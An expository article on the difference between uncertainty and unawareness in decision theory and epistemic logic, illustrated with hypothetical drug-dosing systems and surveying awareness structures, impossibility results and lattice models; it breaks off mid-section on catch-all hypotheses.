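# Unawareness and Uncertainty in AI Systems

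## An unknown value and a missing variable

Uncertainty and unawareness are two kinds of ignorance that decision theory, logic and artificial intelligence treat separately. An agent (a person, firm or program that has to choose) is uncertain when it has a question but lacks the answer, and unaware when it does not have the question. The two can look the same from outside for years, because both kinds of agent may state the same probabilities and take the same actions.

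### Two dosing systems

A hypothetical drug works for 90% of patients who do not take a certain dietary supplement and 30% of those who do. One in three patients takes the supplement. An alternative drug works for 60% of patients in each group. Two automated systems choose between the drugs for each new patient. One system's patient record has a field for the supplement, which is blank, while the other's has no such field.

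The blank-field system averages over the two possible entries:

2/3 × 90% + 1/3 × 30% = 70%

The no-field system also arrives at 70%, because it relies on past results and the drug worked for 70% of earlier patients. That rate reflects the third of them who were taking the supplement, whether or not anyone recorded it. Both systems compare 70% with 60% and prescribe the drug. About seventy of every hundred such patients get better, so both systems would score equally well if their stated probabilities were checked against outcomes.

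Suppose now that someone could phone the patient and ask. The blank-field system can work out what the call is worth before anyone makes it. A patient who turns out not to take the supplement gets the drug, with a 90% chance of success; a patient who does take it gets the alternative, with 60%. Before the answer comes in, the expected success rate is

2/3 × 90% + 1/3 × 60% = 80%

The call raises the average chance by ten percentage points, all from the supplement takers, whose chances go from 30% to 60%. The no-field system cannot calculate this gain because it has no variable for supplement use. Ten thousand more records of the same kind would only make its 70% estimate more precise.

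Suppose the supplement then becomes more popular, until two-thirds of patients take it. The drug's true success rate falls to 1/3 × 90% + 2/3 × 30% = 50%, below the alternative. The blank-field system can predict this drop because it can calculate the rate for any share *s* of patients who take the supplement (90% minus 60% times *s*). The drug falls below the alternative once *s* passes one half, so news of rising supplement sales is enough for the system to switch. The no-field system doesn't connect that news to the drug, so it keeps predicting a 70% success rate while half its patients fail to improve.

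| Policy | One patient in three takes the supplement | Two in three take it |
|---|---|---|
| Drug for everyone | 70% | 50% |
| Alternative for everyone | 60% | 60% |
| Ask, then choose | 80% | 70% |

Many missing variables do no harm. *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) gives the example of choosing a route to work. Construction sites and ambulance traffic affect the journey, and hardly anyone thinks of them all, but a commuter with a good estimate of how long each route takes loses nothing by leaving them out. The no-field system likewise loses nothing as long as nobody can ask about the supplement and the share of patients taking it stays constant, but those are strong conditions.

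### What the terms mean

A *variable* is anything that can take one of several values, such as whether the patient takes the supplement or whether the drug works. A *state space* is the set of complete descriptions of the world, or states, that a model distinguishes, and a *credence* is the probability an agent assigns to a state or a set of states. For a patient on the drug, the blank-field system has four states, which are no supplement and the drug works (60%), no supplement and it fails (about 7%), supplement and it works (10%), and supplement and it fails (about 23%). The no-field system has two states, "works" (70%) and "fails" (30%), each of which combines two of the blank-field system's states.

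In their survey, Dekel and colleagues illustrate the same lumping with an example about rain and revolution. An agent can spend money on an umbrella, save it, or invest it in Haiti, and thinks only about the weather. For this agent, "rain" is a single state, although it covers rain with a revolution and rain without one. The investment returns 10 without a revolution and loses 100 with one, so the agent has no definite payoff for investing when it rains. The no-field system does have a number to use, the average over past patients. This may be more treacherous, because nothing about the average looks incomplete.

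A system is *uncertain* when it represents a variable or event but does not know the variable's value or whether the event holds. It is *unaware* when it does not have the variable or event in mind, and so has no belief about it, not even the belief that it does not know. In *Unawareness and Partitional Information Structures*, Modica and Rustichini (1999) treat certainty, uncertainty and unawareness as the three conditions a person can be in toward a statement such as "it rains". A certain person knows whether it is true, and an uncertain person knows that he does not know. An unaware person does not know, does not know that he does not know, and so on without end, and he would be surprised by either rain or its absence. Decision theory at the time allowed an agent to be uncertain about which state was the true one but never ignorant of the state space itself.

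An agent with only a vague idea of the odds is still uncertain, not unaware. Economists since Frank Knight have distinguished risk, where the agent can put probabilities on the possibilities, from ambiguity, where the agent knows the possibilities but struggles to put numbers on them. Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, adds unawareness, where the agent cannot conceive of all the relevant possibilities. If the blank-field system had only a rough idea of how many patients take the supplement, it would face ambiguity, and it could still ask. An explicit "unknown" entry in the field would not make it unaware either. *A Four-Valued Graph Model for Conflict Resolution* (2026) has such a value for options that a decision maker has grounds neither to accept nor to reject, and treats it separately from which options the decision maker's model contains.

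The survey by Dekel and colleagues offers a practical test for unawareness. When someone has not foreseen a possibility, a remark that carries no ordinary information can change their decision. Hearing that patients may or may not take the supplement would not change the blank-field system's numbers, but it may prompt a doctor who has been relying on the no-field system to make a phone call. The test also separates unawareness from a credence of zero, since someone who has considered a possibility and dismissed it learns nothing from hearing it named. Li (2008), in *Information Structures with Unawareness*, illustrates the point with Sherlock Holmes. Watson knows that the dog did not bark but draws no conclusion, because the question of an intruder has not occurred to him. When asked whether there could have been one, he answers at once that there was not, even though the question gave him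 no new fact about the night. Li therefore models information as both facts and the set of questions the agent has in mind.

Dekel and colleagues say that an unforeseen possibility need only be absent from the agent's thinking at the moment of choice. The agent may still be able to conceive of it, as Watson obviously could of an intruder. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) takes a similarly broad view of causes, suggesting that an agent who consistently neglects a variable's influence counts as unaware of the variable, or at least of its relevance. Its example is a governor in colonial India who paid a bounty for dead cobras, which led people to breed them. The governor presumably knew that snakes can breed in captivity but did not consider this when setting the bounty. A third dosing system that records the supplement but never uses the entry in its success formula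 would be in the same position, and it would treat patients exactly as the system with no field for it does.

### Suspecting that something is missing

An agent can also believe that its model may be missing something relevant without being able to say what, which is called *awareness of unawareness*. In *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) borrow an example from the economist Oliver Hart, who failed to foresee, when planning his own house, that city regulations might rule out the driveway where he wanted it. Anyone building a house can expect some unpleasant surprise while unaware of such a regulation, but expecting the regulation itself requires having thought of it.

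The definition uses belief rather than knowledge because an agent may be unable to know that there is something she fails to grasp. *Knowing that you do not know everything* (Rathke, 2026) assumes only that whatever an agent knows is true and that an agent who knows something also knows what follows from it. Let Ω be the set of all states, and KΩ the set of states in which the agent knows Ω. Most models make the two sets equal. Rathke allows KΩ to be smaller and treats the remainder as what the agent fails to grasp. Suppose the agent knew that she was in the remainder. Since whatever she knows is true, she would be in it. But being in the remainder implies being in Ω, so she would also know Ω and would therefore be in KΩ, outside the remainder. No state satisfies both, so she can never know that she is in the remainder.

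From this Rathke argues that an agent cannot know whether she knows everything, since introspection reveals nothing whether or not there is a gap. This second step is more a matter of interpretation than the first. An agent who discovers a new event learns that her earlier knowledge was incomplete, but not whether anything is still missing. A hospital that adds a supplement field to its form after a run of bad results has good grounds to suspect that the form lacks other fields too, but it has no proof and could not say which ones.

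Suspicion of this kind can show in behaviour. Piermont (2017), in *Introspective Unawareness and Observable Choice*, studies a decision maker who is unaware of some options and aware of being so. Such a person may refuse to commit to future choices, even when the contract can specify a different action for each way the uncertain events might turn out. Uncertainty alone cannot explain the refusal, because the contract can already cover every event the person is uncertain about. In the drug case, a hospital might decline to commit to prescribing rules for five years, even though the rules could mention every field on the form, because it worries about fields the form does not have.

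### Error, forgetting and inattention

Error is a false belief about something the system does represent. For example, a supplement field may contain "no" for a patient who takes the supplement, or a formula may give the wrong success rate for a correct entry.

Forgetting can lead to either uncertainty or unawareness. A hospital that erases the supplement entries but keeps the field becomes uncertain, while one that deletes the field becomes unaware. *Introspective forgetting*, by Van Ditmarsch, Herzig and colleagues, models the first kind, in which agents forget a variable's value and know that they have forgotten it, and contrasts it with forgetting that leaves agents unaware of the variable itself.

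Inattention means having knowledge but not using it. *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (2025) gives the example of someone who knows the colour of her smartphone but does not have it in mind while reading a cookbook. The paper counts this as a lack of awareness while it lasts, which makes inattention close to unawareness. In practice, a prompt can end inattention, but it doesn't help when a record has no field for the answer.

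### Known unknowns and unknown unknowns

The popular vocabulary comes from a press briefing in February 2002, at which Donald Rumsfeld, then US defence secretary, distinguished known unknowns from "the ones we don't know we don't know". American defence contractors had been using the terms "known unknowns" and "unknown unknowns" since the 1960s. Li opens with Rumsfeld's words, which capture the fact that a person can also fail to know that they don't know something. A simple contrast between knowing and not knowing leaves this out. The supplement is a known unknown for the blank-field system and an unknown unknown for the no-field system.

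Rumsfeld's phrase also covers cases that belong in a different category. In the earlier example of the field that wrongly reads "no", the system does not know that the patient takes the supplement, and it does not know that it does not know. This is literally an unknown unknown, but the variable is in the record, and rechecking the entry would correct the error. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024) objects to defining unawareness in terms of failed knowledge, a tradition it traces to Modica and Rustichini, because such definitions limit what a model can cover. Modica and Rustichini were themselves working with knowledge, which is always true, and left false belief as a question for later.

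The vocabulary also has no term for the suspicion that a list of questions is incomplete. Someone who says there are unknown unknowns is already aware of being unaware, unlike someone who thinks the list is complete.

In *Knowing Isn't Understanding*, Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026) apply the same vocabulary to AI agents that take the initiative in helping their users. They argue that such agents treat ignorance only as uncertainty about variables already in the task description, so low uncertainty may mean only that the agent is confident within an incomplete picture. They sorted published approaches by the kind of ignorance each could handle and judged that none fully handled unknown unknowns. Systems that work out a problem jointly with the user, such as by asking clarifying questions, came closest, handling them partially. They based these judgments on their own reading of the literature and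 ran no experiment, but the no-field system has the defect they describe.

### Where the idea comes from

The formal study of unawareness began in computer science, as an attempt to fix a problem in the logic of knowledge. In standard logics, an agent knew every logical consequence of what it knew, a defect that the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka had named logical omniscience in 1962. No person, and no machine with finite time, reasons this way. In *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, Fagin and Halpern (1985) proposed several logics for both people and machines that avoid the defect. In one of them, an agent must be aware of a concept before it can have beliefs about it.

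Economists began studying unawareness in the 1990s through their work on contracts. Real contracts and constitutions assign broad rights and leave a great deal unspecified. An obvious explanation is that their writers cannot think of everything that might happen, but in the standard models they had a complete list of possibilities. Modica and Rustichini published a first formal treatment of unawareness in 1994. Four years later, Dekel and colleagues showed that, under a few mild conditions, the usual way of modelling knowledge with a single state space cannot represent unawareness.

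*Awareness* (Schipper, 2014) describes the computer scientists as open-minded about what awareness should mean, because they wanted to model limited reasoning of every sort. The economists wanted a narrower notion, in which an agent reasons faultlessly about everything it can conceive of but cannot conceive of some things. The economists' models nevertheless turned out to be equivalent in expressive power to a subclass of those that grew out of Fagin and Halpern's work.

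## The logic of knowledge and awareness

### Knowledge as a set of possibilities

Logicians usually model what an agent knows by the states it cannot rule out. In the dosing example, *t* means "the patient takes the supplement", *w* means "the drug works" and ¬ means "not", so the four states are (t, w), (t, ¬w), (¬t, w) and (¬t, ¬w). A possible-worlds model, or Kripke structure, specifies which states the agent considers possible in each state. These states are *accessible* from that state. The agent knows a statement if it is true in every accessible state.

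Before treatment, the blank-field system can rule nothing out, so all four states are accessible. If the patient then fails to improve, two remain, (*t*, ¬*w*) and (¬*t*, ¬*w*). The system now knows ¬*w*, because ¬*w* holds in both, but it knows neither *t* nor ¬*t*. The same two states would be accessible whichever were true, so "the system does not know *t*" also holds in both. The system therefore knows that it does not know *t*.

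Here accessibility sorts the states into separate groups, one for "worked" and one for "failed". Whenever it does so, three principles hold. Write Kp for "the agent knows p" and → for "implies":

- Kp → p (whatever the agent knows is true)
- Kp → KKp (an agent who knows something knows that it knows it)
- ¬Kp → K¬Kp (an agent who does not know something knows that it does not know it)

Logicians call the last principle *negative introspection*. It gives a false result for the no-field system, which sees the same outcomes as the blank-field system and so has the same accessible states. In the model, the no-field system therefore knows that it does not know whether the patient takes the supplement. This is false, because the system has no such question. In the model, it also knows that the patient either takes the supplement or does not, since this is true in every state. Halpern and Rêgo,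 in *Interactive Unawareness Revisited*, describe a novice investor who has never heard of a price-earnings ratio. In a standard model, this investor knows every tautology about price-earnings ratios.

### Adding an awareness set

Fagin and Halpern, in the full version of their paper from 1988, kept the states and the accessibility relation and added one component. At each state the agent has an *awareness set*, a list of the statements it is aware of there. This gives three notions where the standard model has one:

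- Lp, *implicit knowledge*: p is true in every accessible state.
- Ap, *awareness*: p is in the awareness set.
- Kp, *explicit knowledge*: Lp and Ap both hold.

To see them come apart, change the example so that the drug never fails in a patient who does not take the supplement. The state (¬t, ¬w) drops out, and after a failure the only accessible state is (t, ¬w). Both systems now implicitly know that the patient takes the supplement. The blank-field system also knows it explicitly and could fill in the field. The no-field system has an awareness set made up only of statements about whether the drug works, with these results:

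| Statement, after a failure | Implicit knowledge | Awareness | Explicit knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug failed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The patient takes the supplement | Yes | No | No |
| The patient takes the supplement or does not | Yes | No | No |
| This system is unaware of the supplement | Yes | No | No |

In the last row, the system has the same awareness set in every accessible state, so it implicitly knows what it is unaware of. Schipper finds this hard to interpret, and objects to implicit knowledge more generally. He compares it to Isaac Newton saying that he knows the theory of relativity but is unaware of it. Some researchers read implicit knowledge as what the agent would know if it became aware, but Schipper replies that becoming aware may also change the agent's information. Economists want knowledge that can guide decisions and that experimenters could detect in choices,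 so some characterise awareness through preferences. Schipper's objection has less force when the agent is a dosing program and its designer is using the model, because the designer may well want to know what the program's data would support if someone added a field.

An awareness set can contain any statements at all. Halpern and Rêgo mention that it could hold the statements whose truth the agent can compute within a given time. Schipper suggests that it could hold "A and B" but not "B and A", to model a person who stops reading a list of search results halfway down. Most later work is stricter and adopts the following properties, where ↔ means "if and only if":

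- Kp → Ap. Knowledge implies awareness.
- A¬p ↔ Ap. Awareness is symmetric under negation: an agent who can consider that a patient takes the supplement can also consider that the patient does not.
- Ap ↔ Aq₁ and Aq₂ and so on, for all the basic statements q₁, q₂, … that occur in p. Basic statements *generate* awareness, so an agent aware of *t* and of *w* is aware of everything that anyone can build from them.

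Researchers usually also assume that agents know what they are aware of, meaning that an agent's awareness set is the same in all the states it considers possible. With these restrictions, a short list of basic statements determines the whole awareness set, and *On Translating Epistemic Operators in a Logic of Awareness* (2026) sets up its models this way. It also defines a second relation, which links two worlds when the agent's awareness is the same in both and the worlds agree on every basic statement the agent is aware of. For the no-field system, this relation would link a failure with the supplement to a failure without it.

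### Awareness defined through knowledge

Modica and Rustichini did without a separate awareness set. By their definition an agent is aware of p if it knows p, or knows that it does not know p:

Ap = Kp or K¬Kp

This fits the blank-field system, which knows that it does not know the entry. But the definition is useless alongside full negative introspection, because every agent then counts as aware of every statement. If an agent knows a statement p, it is aware of p by the first half of the definition. If it does not know p, then by negative introspection it knows that it does not, so it is aware of p by the second half.

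Awareness structures avoid this by restricting negative introspection to statements the agent is aware of: if ¬Kp and Ap, then K¬Kp. Under the usual restrictions, the definition then agrees with the awareness set. An agent that is aware of p either knows p or, by the restricted principle, knows that it does not. Conversely, an agent that knows p or knows ¬Kp must be aware of what it knows, and therefore of p, because p and ¬Kp contain the same basic statements.

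Another way to weaken negative introspection is to let the sets of accessible states overlap. Dekel and colleagues test this idea on a longer version of the Holmes and Watson story, adapted from the economist John Geanakoplos. A dog would have barked at a human intruder, and a cat would have howled at an intruding dog. If Watson hears barking, he knows the intruder was human, and if he hears howling, he knows it was a dog. On a silent night there was no intruder, but Watson misses the significance of the silence and still considers all three states possible.

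On the night the dog is silent, Watson does not know that there was a human intruder. He also does not know that he does not know this, because he thinks he could be in a state where the dog barked and he did know. The same holds at every further level, so he looks unaware of a human intruder.

"Watson is unaware of a human intruder" is true only on the silent night, and so is "there was no intruder", so the two are the same event. Watson never knows that there was no intruder, since even on the silent night he considers the alternatives possible. "Watson does not know that there was no intruder" is therefore true in all three states, so he knows it. By Modica and Rustichini's definition, he is then aware of the event "there was no intruder", and therefore of the identical event "Watson is unaware of a human intruder", which he is supposed to be unaware of.

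### The impossibility theorem

Dekel and colleagues showed that the problem goes well beyond Watson. As before, Ω is the set of all states. Call any set of states an *event*. For an event E, let K(E) be the set of states in which the agent knows E and U(E) the set in which the agent is unaware of E. The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in", ∩ means "and", and ∅ is the empty set. Dekel and colleagues do not define U through K. They allow any U that meets three conditions:

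- *Plausibility*: U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E). An agent who is unaware of E does not know E and does not know that it does not know E.
- *KU introspection*: K(U(E)) = ∅. An agent never knows that it is unaware of E in particular.
- *AU introspection*: U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)). An agent who is unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of E.

The plausibility axiom depends on taking "unaware" to mean that the agent has not foreseen the possibility. For example, a doctor working before AIDS was identified was unaware of it, but if someone had asked her what AIDS was, she would have known that she did not know. KU introspection concerns only particular events, and *Interactive Awareness of Unawareness* (Schipper, 2022) shows that an agent can satisfy it and still know that there might be something it is unaware of.

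The theorem also needs *necessitation*, K(Ω) = Ω, which says that the agent always knows whatever is true in every state. The proof takes five steps:

1. Suppose that in some state the agent is unaware of E. By AU introspection, that state is also in U(U(E)).
2. Apply plausibility to the event U(E). The state is in ¬K¬K(U(E)), so the agent does not know that it does not know that it is unaware of E.
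3. By KU introspection K(U(E)) is empty, so its complement ¬K(U(E)) is the whole of Ω.
4. Substitute this into step 2. The state is in ¬K(Ω), so the agent does not know Ω.
5. By necessitation the agent knows Ω in every state. No state can meet the supposition, and U(E) = ∅.

The agent is therefore never unaware of anything. Dropping necessitation does not help much if we keep *monotonicity*, the rule that an agent who knows an event also knows whatever the event implies. Every event implies Ω, and by step 4 an unaware agent does not know Ω, so it cannot know any event. For example, a no-field system of this kind could not know that the drug had failed.

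Dropping both rules makes partial unawareness possible, and Dekel and colleagues give a three-state example. They then rule it out with a weaker requirement, *weak necessitation*, which says that an agent that is aware of a statement should at least know obvious tautologies about it, such as "p implies p". In a single state space, every tautology is true in every state, so an agent that is aware of anything knows Ω. By step 4, an agent that is unaware of even one thing does not know Ω, so it is unaware of everything and knows nothing.

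The dosing systems show the source of the conflict. The no-field system should know that the drug either works or does not, but not that the patient either takes the supplement or does not. Both statements are true in all four states. If knowledge is defined on sets of states, the two statements are the same event, so the system knows both or neither.

### What each model gives up

Dekel and colleagues trace the result to two assumptions behind standard models. Under the first, *real states*, every statement is either true or false in each state, and tautologies are true in all of them. Under the second, *event sufficiency*, if two statements are true in exactly the same states, the agent knows both or neither, and is aware of both or neither.

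Awareness structures do not satisfy event sufficiency. The no-field system's awareness set can contain "the drug works or does not" without containing "the supplement works or does not", even though both are true in every state. Each state is still a complete description of the world, as an outside analyst would give it.

Modica and Rustichini's 1999 model gives up real states. It uses complete states for the analyst and less complete ones for the agent, in which statements that the agent is unaware of are neither true nor false. Li (2008) built a related model. As Schipper explains, its full states are answers to a list of yes-or-no questions, and the agent's own states contain answers only to the questions the agent is aware of. Dekel and colleagues had already pointed toward this approach. States in a standard model describe the world for both the analyst and the agent, and an unaware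 agent's descriptions should be less complete.

One can also keep the single state space and give up one of the rules about knowledge. Rathke (2023) argues in *On the state-space model of unawareness* that necessitation fails for any agent with genuine unawareness, so nobody can use it to refute the standard model. He proposes a revised model that leaves room for unawareness. His objection to necessitation is fair, since the unaware agent in step 4 already fails to know Ω. It helps less with the dosing example, because as long as knowledge attaches to sets of states in one space, the tautology about the drug and the tautology about the supplement are still the same event.

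AU introspection is another condition that could be dropped. Watson's model satisfies plausibility and KU introspection and fails only this condition. Schipper mentions work by Fukuda that drops it to model something like awareness of unawareness. The drawback, as Watson shows, is that an agent may be aware of the event that describes its own unawareness.

### A rich space and a poor space

Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, replaced the single state space with a *lattice* of spaces, ordered by how much each can describe. For any group of spaces, a lattice includes the poorest space that can express everything they express between them, and the richest one limited to what they have in common. The original dosing example needs four spaces:

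| Space | States |
|---|---|
| Supplement and outcome | (t, w), (t, ¬w), (¬t, w), (¬t, ¬w) |
| Supplement only | t, ¬t |
| Outcome only | w, ¬w |
| Neither | one blank state |

*Projections* map states in a richer space to states in a poorer one by dropping whatever the poorer space cannot express. For example, both (t, ¬w) and (¬t, ¬w) project to ¬w in the outcome-only space.

Suppose the true state is (t, ¬w) and both systems have seen the drug fail. The blank-field system considers two states of the rich space possible, (t, ¬w) and (¬t, ¬w). The no-field system considers only ¬w possible, which is a state of the poor space. It is no longer uncertain about the outcome, and the poor space doesn't represent the supplement.

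An event in this model consists of some states in one space together with every fuller description of them. "The patient takes the supplement" contains t, from the supplement-only space, and its fuller descriptions (t, w) and (t, ¬w). Its negation contains ¬t, (¬t, w) and (¬t, ¬w). The outcome-only states and the blank state are in neither event. An agent knows an event if every state it considers possible is in the event, and is aware of the event if those states are in a space that can express it. So the no-field system knows that the drug failed and is unaware of the supplement.

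The model satisfies plausibility, KU introspection, AU introspection and even necessitation, where Ω is now the union of all the spaces. The proof fails at step 3. K(U(E)) is still empty, but its negation now contains only the states in which E can be expressed, rather than the whole of Ω. Step 4 then becomes the statement that the agent does not know "E is true or E is false". In the lattice this is equivalent to being unaware of E, so there is no contradiction.

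Further conditions keep the spaces consistent with one another. The states an agent considers possible must all belong to one space, no richer than the space of the true state, and must include a correct but possibly less detailed description of the true state. When the true state is described in a poorer space, the agent gains no knowledge and loses only what that space cannot express.

Pooling all the states into one space would undo the repair. At (t, ¬w) the no-field system considers only ¬w possible, and in a pooled space ¬w is a different state from (t, ¬w). The system would appear to have ruled out the true state, and the theorem would apply again.

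Halpern and Rêgo prove that lattices and suitably restricted awareness structures are equally expressive by treating the lattice as a logic with three truth values: true, false and undefined. They also find that if "valid" means "always true", adding an axiom that rules out the third value turns the lattice's logic back into the standard logic of knowledge. In *Implicit Knowledge in Unawareness Structures*, Belardinelli and Schipper (2023) transfer features between the two frameworks by defining implicit knowledge for the lattice and extending awareness structures with models that represent each agent's own view.

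### The owner and the buyer

Modeling a single agent, such as the no-field system, requires only the full space and the space the agent thinks in. The other spaces matter when agents reason about each other's unawareness. Heifetz and colleagues illustrate this with the owner and the buyer of a firm worth 100 Taler. The owner has thought only of a possible lawsuit that would lower the firm's value by 10, and the buyer only of a possible innovation that would raise it by 10. Neither knows whether the event they have thought of will happen, and each knows that the other is unaware of it.

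| | Values considered possible | Value attributed to the other person's thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | 90 or 100 | 100 |
| Buyer | 100 or 110 | 100 |

The buyer offers 100. As far as she can tell, she may gain 10 and cannot lose, and the owner should be indifferent. The owner likewise believes that he may gain and cannot lose, and that the buyer should be indifferent, so he accepts. Both strictly prefer to trade, and it is common knowledge that both are willing, meaning that each knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on.

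A standard model in which knowledge is always true cannot produce this combination. A trader is "willing" if they see no possible loss. If it is common knowledge that both traders are willing, there is a set of states in which both are willing and in which neither considers any state outside the set possible. Because knowledge is always true, the buyer always considers the true state possible, so the firm must be worth at least 100 in every state in the set. By the same argument for the owner, it is worth at most 100. Its value is therefore exactly 100 throughout the set, and neither trader can strictly prefer to trade.

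In the lattice, the buyer thinks in the innovation-only space and the owner in the lawsuit-only space. Each believes the other thinks in the blank space, where the firm is worth 100. The buyer's view consists of the innovation-only space and the blank space, so the analyst can describe it without mentioning the lawsuit. An awareness structure has no separate part for the buyer's view. Schipper points out that showing her a diagram of one would make her aware of the lawsuit.

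Heifetz and colleagues stress that neither trader is deluded, because in their model nobody knows something false. This guarantee covers only events, which stay true when someone describes the state more fully. "The firm is worth at least 100" is true in both of the buyer's states, but it becomes false once the description includes a lawsuit and no innovation. The claim is therefore not an event in the model, so the buyer can be wrong about it without counting as deluded.

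### Having the concepts without combining them

In both the lattice and the usual awareness structures, an agent aware of *t* and of *w* is assumed to be aware of everything built from them. Real reasoners often have every concept they need but fail to put them together, and Schipper acknowledges that an inability to connect thoughts might be a feature of unawareness. The third dosing system, for example, records the supplement but leaves it out of its success formula, yet it counts as fully aware in these models.

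Awareness structures allow the modeller to drop the assumption, but that solves only part of the problem. In the version of the example where the drug never fails without the supplement, the third system could have an awareness set that contains "the patient takes the supplement" and "the drug failed" but not "if the drug failed, the patient takes the supplement". After a failure, the only accessible state is still (t, ¬w). The system implicitly knows *t* and is aware of *t*, so by definition it knows *t* explicitly, even though it is not aware of the rule that leads to that conclusion.

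Another of Fagin and Halpern's logics suits this case better. It treats an agent as a society of minds, each with its own cluster of beliefs, and the clusters may contradict one another. One cluster could contain the observation that the drug failed and another the rule about failures, while neither contains the conclusion.

*Theorems and Unawareness* (Galanis, 2007) keeps the several state spaces and lets an agent be unaware of the connections between concepts. A theorem of the form "A implies B" rules out the combination of A without B. For each group of basic questions, the paper therefore adds a question about which combinations of answers the agent considers impossible. An agent can be aware of the basic questions but not this one, and then it rules out no combinations. After a failure, the third system would still consider both answers about the supplement possible. This differs from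 uncertainty about the rule, because an uncertain agent could ask whether the rule held.

The change also affects what agents can conclude about each other. In Galanis's example, Holmes knows that no barking means no intruder and that the dog did not bark, so he knows there was no intruder. Watson is aware only of the question of whether there was an intruder. Under Heifetz and colleagues' conditions on projections, when Watson reasons about a night without an intruder, he would conclude that Holmes knows there was none. Galanis objects that Watson is unaware of any way to find this out, so he should conclude that Holmes does not know. Galanis drops the condition that projections preserve knowledge, which allows two people to disagree about what a third knows without either making a logical mistake.

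One could reply that Watson knows Holmes is cleverer and should allow for some method he has not thought of himself. Galanis answers that nobody could then ever be certain that another person does not know something, which he considers clearly false. That answer goes too far, since Watson could make this allowance for Holmes alone. But Watson would still have to suspect that there is something he has not thought of, and Galanis's model cannot represent that suspicion.

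## Whether a probability can stand in for unawareness

Some economists suspect that unawareness needs no separate theory. Schipper (2011), in *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility*, quotes a referee who reported that readers of the field had come to treat unawareness as little more than another name for a belief with probability zero. On this view, an unaware agent is an ordinary uncertain agent with an odd *prior*, the set of probabilities it holds before seeing evidence. A sceptic who rejects the probability-zero account can still put a small probability on "something else", start from a prior over every hypothesis a computer could state, or replace single probabilities with ranges.

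### Probability zero

If a dosing system has a field for the supplement and gives probability zero to the patient taking it, it must give probability one to the patient not taking it. It therefore predicts that the drug will work for 90% of patients, and it would bet at any odds that the next patient does not take the supplement. The system without the field predicts 70% and cannot formulate the bet.

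Schipper turns this difference into a test based on choices. Given two options *f* and *g* and an event E, *f*ᴇ*g* is the option that pays what *f* pays if E happens and what *g* pays everywhere else. E is *null* for an agent who is indifferent between *f*ᴇ*g* and *h*ᴇ*g* for all options *f*, *g* and *h*, so changing the payoffs on E never matters to them. An agent who gives E probability zero treats E, but not its negation, as null. Schipper proves that an agent is unaware of E exactly when both E and its negation are null for that agent.

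His example is a buyer choosing between three contracts for a firm that may face a lawsuit:

| Contract | Payoff if there is a lawsuit | Payoff if there is none | Payoff as seen by a buyer who has not thought of lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The buyer is liable | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| 2. The seller is liable | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3. The seller is liable, but gets extra money if there is no lawsuit | 100 | 80 | 100 |

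If a buyer assigns probability *p* to the lawsuit and cares only about the average payoff, she values the first contract at 100 − 20*p* and the third at 80 + 20*p*. She is indifferent between the first two contracts only if *p* is 0, and between the last two only if *p* is 1. A buyer who has not thought of lawsuits is indifferent among all three, and no value of *p* produces that indifference.

This test is hard to run on a person, because the contracts that would reveal the unawareness also mention the lawsuit. *A Note on Unawareness and Zero Probability* (Li, 2008) similarly points out that asking someone to rank bets on an event makes them aware of it. Schipper's main result assumes that reading an option never has this effect. If it does, the observer may see a cycle in the person's choices. Suppose a buyer prefers *f* to *g* and *g* to *h*, but reading *h* makes her think of lawsuits,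 and she then prefers *h* to *f*. If asked about *f* and *g* again, she should choose *g*. The observer learns that something has occurred to her, but not what it was.

The test also assumes that the agent maximises expected utility at every level of awareness. Checking this on people would sometimes mean making them unaware again, and Schipper doubts that anyone could design such an experiment. Programs are easier to check because an experimenter can restart one from a saved copy, and mentioning supplements to the no-field system doesn't give it a supplement field.

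Even with a program, the experimenter has to name the event, so the test can confirm only gaps that somebody already suspects. It also can't identify the cause of a gap, because a buyer who understands lawsuits but skipped the clause makes the same choices as one who has never heard of lawsuits.

A sceptic can still reproduce an unaware agent's choices by using zero probabilities. Schipper shows how to do this by pooling the states from every space in the lattice and giving probability zero to those outside the agent's own space. For the no-field system, "works" gets 70%, "fails" gets 30%, and every state that mentions the supplement gets zero. "Takes the supplement" and "does not take it" can both have probability zero only because the pool contains states where neither is true. But the modeller has to build the lattice first, and the zeros cannot be the agent's own beliefs. Schipper observes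 that nobody can sensibly say they give an event probability zero because they are unaware of it, since saying so requires thinking about the event.

Li describes a similar construction, which puts the agent's narrow state space and the full one side by side and moves all the probability from the first to the second when the agent becomes aware. The construction can fit any behaviour, so it predicts nothing unless the modeller adds assumptions about how unawareness works. Adding them defeats the purpose of using zero probabilities to represent unawareness.

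Unawareness can also distort beliefs about events the agent has thought of. In Li's example, an urn holds red, black and white balls, but Alex has not thought of red. If he had, he would give each colour a probability of one third. If he knew about red but ruled it out, keeping the same relative odds for the other two, he would give black and white one half each. But if he is colour-blind and red balls look black to him, his probability for black is two thirds, because he counts both colours as black. Li shows that, without further assumptions about why Alex overlooks red, his probability for black could be anything from one third to two thirds.

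The available options also differ. Someone who gives rain probability zero can consider taking an umbrella on a walk and decide against it. Li notes that someone who has not thought of rain does not have a walk with an umbrella as an option. Similarly, a dosing system that gave the supplement probability zero would assign zero value to phoning the patient about it, whereas the system with no field for supplements would not have that call as an option.

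### Something else

A *catch-all* is the hypothesis that none of the listed hypotheses is true. In a 1962 discussion reproduced in *The “catch-all” factor* (2015), the statistician George Barnard pointed out that probabilities add up to one only if they cover every possibility. He did not think anyone could ever list all the hypotheses that might explain a set of data.

*New theory about old evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) describes a food inspector who tests five dishes for salmonella. She assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes the required precautions and a 20% chance if it does not. All five tests come back positive, which has a probability of 1 in 10 billion for a careful kitchen and about 3 in 10,000 for a careless one. If she started out undecided, she should now be almost certain that the kitchen is careless. Instead, she begins to wonder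 whether the test strips are contaminated.

Suppose she had set aside 1% for a catch-all and divided the rest equally. To update, she needs a *likelihood* for each hypothesis, meaning the probability of five positive tests if that hypothesis is true. The result depends heavily on the likelihood she gives the catch-all:

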